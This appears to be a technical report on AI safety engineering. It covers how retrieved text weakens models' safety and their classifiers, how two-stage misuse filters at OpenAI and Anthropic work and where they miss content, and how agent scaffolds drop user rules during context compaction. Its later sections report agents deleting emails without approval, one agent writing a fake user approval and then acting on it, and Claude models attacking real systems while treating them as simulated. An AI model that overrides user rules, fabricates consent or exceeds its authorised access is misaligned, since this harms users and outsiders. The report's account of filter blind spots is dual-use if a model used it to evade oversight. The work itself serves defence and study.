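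Joren and colleagues therefore had a separate model judge whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question. The best model they tried for this agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult examples. Declining every question with insufficient passages would be too strict, because the main models still answered at least 35 percent of these correctly. Using both the sufficiency judgement and the model's own confidence to decide when to decline worked better, and raised the share of correct answers among the questions answered by up to 10 percent.

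This wouldn't help the user who takes lithium. Joren and colleagues call passages sufficient if they allow a plausible answer to the question, and 10 passages about ibuprofen doses meet that definition even if none of them warns about lithium. Abstaining protects users much less when only the warning is missing than when the answer is missing.

Abstaining also has a drawback, since models sometimes decline questions they have enough information to answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found that even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, declined about 12 percent of such questions.

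Developers can test their own system by deliberately removing the passage it needs. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gives a good design for small models. Each question comes with five passages. In one version, the researchers replace every passage that contains the answer with a highly ranked search result that lacks it. In another, they alter a passage to give a plausible wrong answer. Telling the models to abstain did not protect them against the altered passages.

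For the drug question, a tester would remove only the warning and leave the dosage passages in place. If the system then gives the dose without a warning, it relies entirely on its search to catch this danger. The test doesn't show how often the search fails, so the developer has to measure that separately. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends marking the right source documents for each test question and measuring recall at *k* separately from answer quality. *AuditKIT* (2026), a testing toolkit, also checks whether the final text given to the model still contains a complete set of evidence, which would catch a warning lost to truncation. Both methods need somebody to list the necessary evidence beforehand, so they work in tests but not on new questions from users.

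Better retrieval can reduce the problem. Kim and colleagues rewrote the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, which raised average accuracy on medical exam questions for all nine models compared with ordinary retrieval. But in a review of 40 real skin cases, the system missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, the same number as with ordinary retrieval or no retrieval. For GPT-5.4, one of the two strongest models, the improved retrieval gave no gain over answering without retrieval.

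For a small number of critical rules, it is probably safest to bypass search, so that the rules reach the model however the search ranks documents. A developer can put the rule "ask about lithium and blood thinners before giving an ibuprofen dose" into every prompt, or look up each drug name in a fixed table of interactions. This doesn't work for thousands of rules, and extra instructions can do harm. When Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, the number of Qwen 2.5's document-based answers that met the test's requirements fell from 26 to 9 out of 30. In software agents, even a rule included at the start can later disappear from the context.

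### Retrieved text and the safety of the model

Retrieved passages can weaken the effect of a model's safety training. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the top five paragraphs from a Wikipedia search. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, and most of those became less safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3 percent of the questions without documents and 9.2 percent with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 2 percent.

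Harmful paragraphs explained only a small part of the increase. For 94.7 percent of the questions, two judge models found nothing harmful in any of the five paragraphs, yet Llama-3-8B still answered 7.9 percent of these questions unsafely. In some cases, models put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a paragraph about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on escaping pursuit. In others, they added dangerous details from their training, despite an instruction to use only the documents.

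Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study, published in 2026, only partly confirms this. They supplied the passages directly, so that the quality of a search engine could not affect the results, and asked 346 harmful questions. The shares that the models answered correctly were:

| Model | No passages | Passage with the answer | Related passages without it | Random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
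| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An incorrect answer can also be harmful, so three safety classifiers judged harm separately from correctness. With related passages that lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers about as often as without passages, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often, and Qwen clearly more often. So harmless passages made only some models less safe, whereas An and colleagues' results suggest a general effect. The two studies used different models, and some paragraphs that An and colleagues counted as safe may have contained usable details, although they checked a sample by hand.

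In both studies, a safety test without retrieval was a poor guide to safety with it. Qwen ranked third safest of the five models when given no passages, but least safe when a passage contained the answer.

A poor search engine can also make a system look safe. When given random passages, many models declined to answer only because the passages didn't contain the requested information. If a developer tested a system with a poor search engine and later installed a better one, the number of harmful answers could rise even though the model and its safeguards were unchanged.

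Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, let agents decide when to search. On one set of harmful requests, the refusal rate of a small Llama model fell from 98 to 86 percent when it could search Wikipedia. Adding instructions to consider ethics and safety raised it to 97 percent. The same instructions did not help GPT-4o-mini, which refused 96 percent of requests without search, 85 percent with Wikipedia, and 76 percent with Wikipedia and the instructions, though the last drop could be chance. Yu and colleagues argue that the mere presence of retrieved text makes models less safe, but random, irrelevant passages made all five models safer, which counts against this.

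None of these three studies tested the leading models of 2026, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain.

### Classifiers that read the passages

Many systems have a separate safety classifier, and retrieved text can change its verdicts too. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested five classifiers: three versions of Llama Guard and two OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. Each classifier judged 6,795 harmful questions twice, once with the question by itself and once with five Wikipedia paragraphs added. The researchers measured the flip rate, which is how often the verdict changed.

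On average, 10.9 percent of the verdicts on questions flipped, and 72 percent of these flips went from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing its verdict on 24 percent of the questions, and about nine in ten of those changes were from right to wrong. Of every 100 harmful questions, it newly missed about 22 and newly caught about 2, a loss in recall of roughly 19 percentage points. A test on the questions alone would overstate this classifier's recall by that much if it also read the passages in use.

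She and her colleagues also had the classifiers judge models' answers with and without the paragraphs added to the question. The answers stayed the same, but about 8.4 percent of verdicts flipped. In a sample of 150 flips they checked by hand, the new verdict was worse in 64 percent.

The retrieved paragraphs seem to push verdicts towards "safe". On harmless questions that look suspicious, most changes in verdict corrected a false alarm. A single paragraph caused many of the changes, and adding more made only a modest difference.

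Two simple remedies did little. Having GPT-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the classifiers to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five classifiers, a larger share of the remaining flips on questions were for the worse.

A developer can avoid these flips by giving the classifier the question or the answer without the passages. The classifier would then miss anything harmful in the passages, so the passages need a separate check before they reach the language model.

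## First-stage filters that decide what is examined further

An accurate safety classifier is often a language model itself, so running it on every message is expensive. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, added 23.7 percent to computing costs. Some providers therefore use a first-stage filter, a cheap classifier that screens every message and forwards only some to a slower, more accurate classifier. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for an AI chip, notes the drawback that the more accurate classifier checks only the messages the filter flags.

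### What the filter saves

Suppose a service receives one million messages and its filter forwards 2 percent of them. The slow check then reads 20,000 messages instead of a million. The filter still has to read them all, so the average cost per message is:

Cost = filter's cost + share forwarded × slow check's cost

If the filter costs a hundredth as much as the slow check and passes 2 percent of inputs on to it, the total is 0.01 + 0.02, or 3 percent of the cost of running the slow check on everything.

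The formula fits the figures that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports for two systems built at Anthropic. In the first, the filter was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and forwarded about 10 percent of traffic. The formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10, or 43 percent of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The filter accounts for about 77 percent of that total, which matches the share the paper reports. Forwarding only 2 percent of traffic would have lowered the total from 43 to about 35 percent, so a larger saving required a filter that used less compute.

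The second system uses a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already produces as it writes. For one 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the probe adds so little computation and forwards 5.5 percent of traffic, the second system needs about an eighth as much computation as the first.

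### Setting the threshold

A filter typically gives each message a score and forwards those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but gives the slow check more to read. The following invented figures are for a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful:

| Share forwarded | Messages the slow check reads | Harmful messages forwarded | Harmful messages lost | Extra reads per extra harmful message |
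|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 900 | 100 | |
| 5% | 50,000 | 960 | 40 | 500 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 985 | 15 | 2,000 |

In the first row, 19,100 of the forwarded messages are harmless. The slow check can clear them, so most of their senders will notice at most a short delay. But the slow check never receives the 100 harmful messages that the filter missed, so system recall cannot exceed 90 percent, however good the slow check is.

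It therefore makes sense to choose a threshold with high recall and tolerate many false alarms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a filter for biology content whose threshold gives a recall of at least 0.95. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their first system's filter so that it flagged "the vast majority" of examples from Anthropic's internal attack tests. In both cases, the recall is known only for the kind of examples used to choose the threshold.

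Other designs let the filter decide the clear cases by itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe with two thresholds, where a language model reads the cases that score between them. Outside that range, the probe's decision presumably stands. If so, the language model can't correct the probe's most confident errors, whether they are missed cases or false alarms.

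Sending more borderline cases to the second check may not help much. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared a narrow and a wide range of borderline scores. On four of five datasets, the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, changed by only a few thousandths. Perhaps the filter was confident in most of its remaining errors, so they fell outside both ranges. Recall could also have risen while precision fell, leaving F1 nearly unchanged.

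### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning monitor

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with a two-tier system to guard against biological misuse. The first tier is a fast classifier that decides only whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the response contains dangerous help, such as assistance with a weapon. The system scans the user's messages, the agent's calls to external tools and the final output.

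The topic classifier doesn't have to recognise danger, which is an easier task, but it forwards students' homework questions along with everything else about biology. The published figures are:

| Stage | What it has to recognise | Recall | Precision | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology among all content | 0.960 | 0.737 | Content representative of real traffic, with synthetic labels |
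| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content within biology | 0.838 | 0.647 | Difficult examples with labels from biology experts |

The table gives precision but not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless or irrelevant content that a stage flags. Calculating that rate requires knowing how common the target content is, which OpenAI doesn't publish. If 2 percent of content were about biology, the topic classifier would forward 2.6 percent of all content (0.02 × 0.960 / 0.737), and its false-alarm rate would be about 0.7 percent.

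Multiplying the two recalls gives 0.80, but the system's recall could be well above or below that, because the two tiers were tested on different data. The classifier's recall covers all biology content, most of it presumably harmless, and dangerous messages may be easier or harder to recognise as biology. The monitor's recall comes from examples chosen to be difficult, including attacks that an earlier version had missed. To calculate the system's recall, OpenAI would have to run both tiers on the same set of dangerous conversations, then report what share the classifier forwarded and what share of those the monitor caught. The GPT-5 system card, published a month later, doesn't report these shares, because OpenAI reused the same classifiers and repeated the earlier results.

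In July 2026, OpenAI did publish end-to-end recall, in its system card for the GPT-5.6 models. For two of the three models, the first tier now also included classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and a flag from any classifier was enough to forward the content. The results for the two tiers together were:

| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on the model's output | Overall recall |
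|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The card doesn't define "overall", but it probably means that the system flagged the prompt, the output or both. If so, checking prompts as well as output adds only 0.8 percentage points to recall in cybersecurity. If the two checks erred independently, overall recall would be about 95 percent, so they evidently tend to miss the same cases.

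The test set combined borderline or high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples. OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the cases from real traffic. If an earlier filter had flagged them, the set would contain too few of the cases that filters tend to miss, and the measured recall would be too high.

The 2026 figures also don't include each tier's recall or any false-alarm rate. The system missed 19.4 percent of the cybersecurity cases, but an outsider can't tell whether the topic classifiers failed to forward them or the reasoning monitor cleared them. An engineer needs to know this to decide which tier to improve.

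Outside tests can give quite different numbers. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the strongest GPT-5.6 model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99 percent of safe ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the later model, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9 percent of the prompts it should have refused and allowed 95.3 percent of benign ones. Astra still has the two-tier system, but its score also counts refusals by the model itself, so the improvement may have little to do with the filter. SecureBio's refusal rates also aren't directly comparable with the 94.8 percent recall, because the prompts differ and SecureBio may want models to refuse some requests that OpenAI permits.

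When the filter misses a harmful request, the model may still refuse it. Without the two-tier system, ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9 percent of a set of challenging prompts written by testers with doctorates in biosafety-related fields. OpenAI trains its newer models' refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same cases.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

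Anthropic's filters look for signs of harmful content, not just for a topic. In the system with the probe, the filter also affects the verdict on the cases it forwards. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the final score as:

Final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

If the probe gives an exchange a score of −1, which is high enough to forward it, and the second-stage classifier gives it +1, the final score is −0.10. A system that blocked only positive scores would let the exchange through. Even so, combining the two scores worked better in the researchers' tests than using either alone, probably because the probe and the classifier make different errors.

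The researchers ran the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage forwarded about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99 percent of what it received. Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. That figure would include any correct refusals, so the share wrongly refused may be lower.

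Neither stage has a published recall. Instead, the researchers paid testers to find attacks that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
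| Two stages with a small language model as filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Two stages with a probe as filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

These results suggest that a first-stage filter need not make a system much weaker. The two-stage system with a small language model had almost the same rate as the single classifier, at less than a fifth of the cost. But the two-stage system also had newer classifiers and faced partly different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found attacks on the two-stage system that worked across all the questions.

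The probe system's apparent advantage is less certain. With only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.028 per 1,000, which is higher than any rate in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues ran another test that gives a better idea of what a probe misses. They used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they hadn't used for training. They set a probe's threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations, and about 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded. A first-stage filter would have a lower threshold and flag more, so on these exchanges it should miss no more than 1.4 percent of the attacks. However, this probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, and the production system needed a new probe for Sonnet 4.5.

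We can't calculate the production system's end-to-end recall from these numbers. Measuring it would require running both stages on the same set of dangerous exchanges. The result might still not hold for ordinary traffic, and checking that would require examining a sample of the messages the filter did not flag.

### Languages, long inputs and content the filter never receives

OpenAI argues that one missed response matters less than it seems, since somebody planning a biological attack would probably need help many times. But if the filter missed the first request because it handles the user's language badly, it may well miss the later ones too.

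A filter can have high average recall and still miss many messages in one language. Suppose it catches 60 percent of biology messages in one language, which accounts for 2 percent of all biology messages, and 96 percent in all other languages. Its overall recall is 0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.60, or about 0.953, which still meets OpenAI's minimum of 0.95. The ChatGPT agent card includes a test of the model in several languages, but OpenAI reports only one recall figure for each safeguard tier, with no breakdown by language.

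In the Lebanese helpline study, the best result came from English translations rather than the original Arabic, though the difference could be due to chance. Translation might also help a filter, but it adds another early stage where errors can occur. Developers can find differences in recall between languages by measuring it separately for each language their users write in.

A filter that reads only part of a long input can miss dangerous content in the rest. If it reads the first 20,000 tokens of a 100,000-token report, and the one dangerous passage is equally likely to be anywhere, it has a one in five chance of seeing that passage. The test in which 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded also cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so its result doesn't cover longer exchanges. The cut applied only to the test data, and the production probe monitors exchanges while the model writes.

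A filter that reads the whole text can still miss a dangerous passage if it averages its scores over all of it. A passage of 200 tokens makes up only 0.2 percent of a 100,000-token report, so it would barely change the average. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, and both much shorter and much longer windows gave worse results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports errors on short inputs separately, so good results on short texts don't hide bad ones on long texts.

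Added text can also change a classifier's verdict when the classifier reads the whole input, as She et al. found with retrieved paragraphs. If a first-stage filter wrongly cleared a harmful question for this reason, the second stage would never see it.

A filter that reads single messages misses harm that is apparent only from the rest of the conversation. For example, "How long should it stay at that temperature?" could be about bread or about growing a dangerous bacterium. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that read input and output together had less than half the vulnerability rate of separate input and output classifiers, which suggests that context helps. It also cost 50 percent more to run, so the researchers added a filter in front of it. The filters in both two-stage systems also read the whole exchange. If they had read single messages, the second stage would have received the context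 only for messages that looked suspicious on their own.

Software can't always put the parts of a conversation together to read it in full. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a separate monitor that looks for agents acting outside their instructions. Some requests from developers' software arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor checks them but can't join them into one history or automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to an older interface in which the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

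A filter may not receive the content of some file types and tool calls at all. The two-tier system for ChatGPT agent scans tool calls, but OpenAI describes the test data for both tiers as prompts and generations and gives no separate figure for tool calls. OpenAI tested how the model itself responds to images, but published no recall for the topic classifier on images or uploaded files. Buyers can ask a provider which kinds of content the filter reads, and whether it reads the original file or only text that another program extracted.

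A filter may not receive all the content it is supposed to read. While developing their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could let attacks through, and they recommend testing the complete system as users will encounter it. A developer can write a harmless test message that the filter should flag, send it through every interface, in every supported file type and as a tool result, and check that it reaches the second stage.

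## Agent scaffolds: lost instructions and false descriptions of the environment

A software agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that runs the model in a loop and decides what text it receives. The model has no memory of earlier calls, so a rule missing from that text can't affect the model's next action unless training has already taught the model to behave that way.

### What a scaffold does on each turn

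At the start of a turn, the scaffold assembles the model's context. This usually contains the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the conversation with the user, saved notes from earlier sessions, and tool results, such as the contents of a file. The scaffold then calls the model and reads its reply. If the reply specifies an action, such as sending an email, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the history and starts the next turn.

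Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once. Some of the programming and research tasks used to test agents in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) produce several hundred thousand tokens per run. The scaffold therefore has to trim the context. It may replace old tool results with a short placeholder or use compaction, which replaces the earlier context with a summary. Most scaffolds do this when the context is 90 to 95 percent full.

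Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had language models summarise histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens, depending on the model and the kind of history.

### How "ask before deleting files" disappears

Suppose an agent is working on somebody's computer:

1. The user writes, "Tidy up this project folder. Ask before deleting files."
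2. The agent reads through the folder, finds three old backups, asks about them, and deletes them when the user agrees.
3. Hours later, file contents have nearly filled the context. The scaffold sends the whole history to a language model, often the same one, and asks for a summary that will let the work continue.
4. The summary reads, "Goal: tidy the project folder. Done: sorted the reports, deleted three old backups. Next: remove the duplicate images."
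5. The scaffold discards the history and starts a new context with the system message, the summary and an instruction to continue.
6. The model deletes the duplicate images without asking.

The summary is accurate and contains everything the model needs to finish the job. The model is as careful in step 6 as it was in step 2, but the rule is no longer in its context. Nothing indicates to the user or the scaffold that a sentence is missing.

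The effect of compaction depends heavily on where the rule is stored. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave three models the same rules in different places and then compacted the history. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which many scaffolds leave untouched. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, by 45 when it was in saved memory, and by 33 when it came from a tool, such as in a policy document the agent had opened.

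### Forbidden actions after compaction

In Chen's main experiment, each scripted session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work followed, and then a request that would break the rule. A program checked the model's final action, for instance by looking at the recipient's address. The experiment had 1,323 sessions, covering seven models, nine rules and seven conditions. Four of the conditions, with 189 sessions each, were:

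| Condition | Sessions in which the model broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule | 47% |
| Rule in the full history | 0% |
| History compacted | 30% |
| History compacted, rule added back word for word | 0% |

After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rule in 59 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19 percent and GLM-5.1 in none. DeepSeek broke the rule in only 37 percent of sessions when it had never received it, and Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. Each figure comes from 27 sessions, so the difference between DeepSeek's two rates could be chance.

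To find out whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen had another language model check 405 compacted contexts from five of the models. Where the rule had survived, the agent never broke it (0 of 90 sessions). Where it had disappeared, the agent broke it in 38 percent of 315 sessions. These figures include sessions in which Chen deliberately made the rule more likely to disappear, so they don't show how often ordinary compaction drops a rule. They do show what happens when it does. The product rule applies here too:

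Violation rate = share of rules dropped × violation rate when dropped = 0.78 × 0.38 = 0.30

The second factor is well below 1 partly because models refuse some requests without being told to. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. A safety test that covers only general norms would miss most of the effect.

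Chen also had models work from each other's summaries. The shares of sessions with a violation, based on 15 sessions per combination and only the company-specific rules, were:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because it wrote good summaries. When it worked from another model's summary, it broke the rule about half the time. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, drives the failure. That is mostly right, but the acting model also matters, since the three agents broke the rule at rates ranging from 33 to 93 percent when given DeepSeek's summaries.

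Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more realistic task. They based it on an incident reported in February 2026, where an agent deleted a user's emails despite being told to confirm first. In their version, an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b had to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The scaffold compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, but never approved a deletion.

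The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The instruction remained in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those, or 8 percent. In the 75 sessions where the instruction was gone, it deleted emails in 28, or 37 percent, which is close to Chen's 38 percent. The match may be partly chance, since the 100 sessions came from only 20 different histories, each continued five times.

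### Which rules the summaries drop

In their main test, Wang and colleagues placed one of 15 rules in the first message of a long history and checked whether it was still in the compacted version. Across eight compaction methods and three kinds of history, an average of 17 percent of the rules survived, with individual results ranging from 0 to 98 percent. Two of the methods don't write a summary and kept almost none of the rules. Without them, the average would be about 23 percent.

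How many rules a summary kept depended heavily on the prompt used to request it. On long research tasks, GPT-5.4-mini kept 26 percent of the rules when the prompt was a general request for anything useful for continuing the task, and 98 percent when the prompt had a separate heading for constraints and preferences. The second prompt did not help with ordinary chats, where the same model kept only 7 percent. Wang and colleagues made each chat history by joining more than 100 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably have treated a rule in the first message as out of date.

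Rules about how to work, such as "always do a web search before answering", survived least often. Preferences, such as metric units, tended to survive more often. Survival also depended on where in the session a rule appeared. With the better of its two prompts, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 percent of the rules at the start of a tool-using session, 57 percent of those in the middle and 80 percent of those at the end. Users often state their conditions at the start, where the model lost rules most often.

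Salle and colleagues checked whether summaries of agents' own long runs kept the rules the agents had been given. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The task prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back.

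Part of this rise may come from the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, and compacted least often of the three models analysed. The later averages therefore come mostly from the models that lose more rules. All three had been asked to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist" in their summaries.

The same researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions of people working with an agent. The summaries written at compaction kept 81 percent of the 269 instructions still in force. They lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone.

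### Why task scores barely move

These losses are hard to notice from task scores alone. Salle and colleagues varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Across that range, the average number of compactions per run fell from about 15 to 2 for GPT-5.4 and from about 5 to less than 1 for Claude Opus 4.6, but neither model's scores changed measurably. The older GPT-5.3-Codex, however, scored about 0.38 instead of 0.60 on one benchmark with the earliest compaction.

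Their explanation is that an agent's work is mostly in files. If a summary omits the name of a function, the agent can find it in the files. A rule such as "don't use the internet" is usually only in the conversation, so once a summary drops it, the agent can't look it up. The benchmark score also measures whether the program works, which doesn't depend on whether the agent obeyed the rule. An agent that forgets a ban on copying might even score higher.

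This part of the study shows that rules disappear, but not that agents then break them. Some agents did cheat on ProgramBench, but they began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could even cause the rule to be lost, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to repeat it in its summary.

### Why the studies report different losses

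The three studies agree that compaction drops rules, but they disagree widely about how many:

| | Chen | Wang and colleagues | Salle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Short scripted sessions | About 100,000 tokens, partly joined from separate conversations | Agents' own long runs; real coding sessions |
| Rules | One company rule or safety norm per session | One of 15 user rules, in the first message | Three rules against cheating; 269 user instructions |
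| Share that survived | 22% | 17% | About two thirds at the first compaction; 81% in real sessions |
| Effect measured | Forbidden actions | Choices in test questions; deleted emails | Task scores |

Most of the gap between 17 and 81 percent probably comes from what the researchers counted. More than a third of the instructions in the real sessions describe what to build, which a summariser needs for the next step. Wang and colleagues left such instructions out. Of the rules about how to work and what to leave alone, about 64 percent survived in the real sessions. Salle and colleagues also used a looser standard, accepting a rule that the summary clearly implied, while Wang and colleagues told their judge to be strict.

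The rest may be because Wang and colleagues tested mainly small or open models and put every rule at the very beginning. Chen's figure is low because Chen tightly limited the length of the summary. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23 to 88 percent, and violations fell from 28 to 7 percent. The real sessions are probably the best guide to current coding agents, and in those sessions the summaries lost more than one in three of the rules about what the agent must not do.

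### Keeping rules outside the summary

One remedy is to store important rules separately and add them back, word for word, after each compaction. In Chen's experiment, this brought violations back to 0 percent for all seven models. The added text averaged about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history. Adding the rules back didn't make the models overcautious either. In a separate test with requests that the rules allowed, the models completed 99 percent of the requests when the rule was added back, compared with 90 percent when it was in the full, uncompacted history.

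Wang and colleagues used a small language model to identify which sentences are rules. It reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction into a list. The model captured between 90 and 95 percent of the rules, depending on the kind of history. It did worst on rules about actions, such as "don't send any emails on my behalf", capturing 88 percent on average. These are often the rules that matter most for safety. The model also reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a rule in a policy document.

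The researchers tested the effect with questions that had two answers, one that followed the rule and one that broke it. When the list was added after the summary, gpt-oss-120b chose correctly 93 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent, close to guessing, with the summary alone. With the complete history, which had the rule at the start, it chose correctly only 59 to 71 percent of the time. A rule can therefore lose its effect in a long context even when compaction has not removed it. Chen found no violations with the full history, probably because Chen's sessions were much shorter.

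Adding a rule back doesn't guarantee the agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction once after compaction in the email test, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one case it wrote text that looked like the user's approval and then acted on it. Chen's 0 percent result came from a single decision right after compaction, whereas the email agent kept working for many turns.

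A rule about an action as serious as deletion is safer in the scaffold's code. The delete tool in the email test ran as soon as the model called it. Requiring the user to click a button first would have prevented the unapproved deletions in all 30 sessions where they occurred, whatever the summary contained. This approach works for rules a program can check, such as a spending limit, but hardly for one like "don't be pushy with customers".

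Stored rules are also vulnerable to false messages. In another of Chen's tests, a message falsely claiming to come from the operator cancelled the stored rule, and the models then broke the rule in 17 percent of sessions. Labelling the rule as one that no message could override reduced the rate only to 10 percent. The model receives the real rule and the false message as text in the same context and cannot reliably identify who wrote each.

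### Test environments that were not isolated

Sometimes the instructions reach the model intact but describe its environment falsely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in tests of how well its Claude models can break into computers. The prompts described the test environment, which an outside company had built, as a simulation without internet access. In fact, a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

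A model's caution about harming outsiders depends on whether it treats them as real. A model told that there is no internet can infer that any machine it can reach is part of the exercise. The prompts also didn't specify which machines the models were allowed to attack, so the models had no explicit limit to follow if the description of the environment was wrong.

In July 2026, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. It revised this view in September. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it found that the models had also discounted evidence that the description of their environment was false.

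The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1 percent of its actions. This comparison overstates the difference, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it and did for 27 percent of its actions. But for the other 72 percent of actions, it described the results as part of the simulation.

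The comparison is fairer for an unreleased research model that spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real. During those tests, it took 31 percent of the evidence as a sign that the connection was real, while a separate copy that saw the same evidence piece by piece took 66 percent that way.

Anthropic also edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident and let the model continue from there. At one decision point, stronger hints that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model mentioned that it might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model still acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs, with or without the hints. Telling it plainly that the machine was live on the public internet did stop the planned action, although in 22 percent of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

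Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model continued from about 69 to 23 percent, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. The model lacked a clear statement of what it was allowed to access.

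### How much the setup explains

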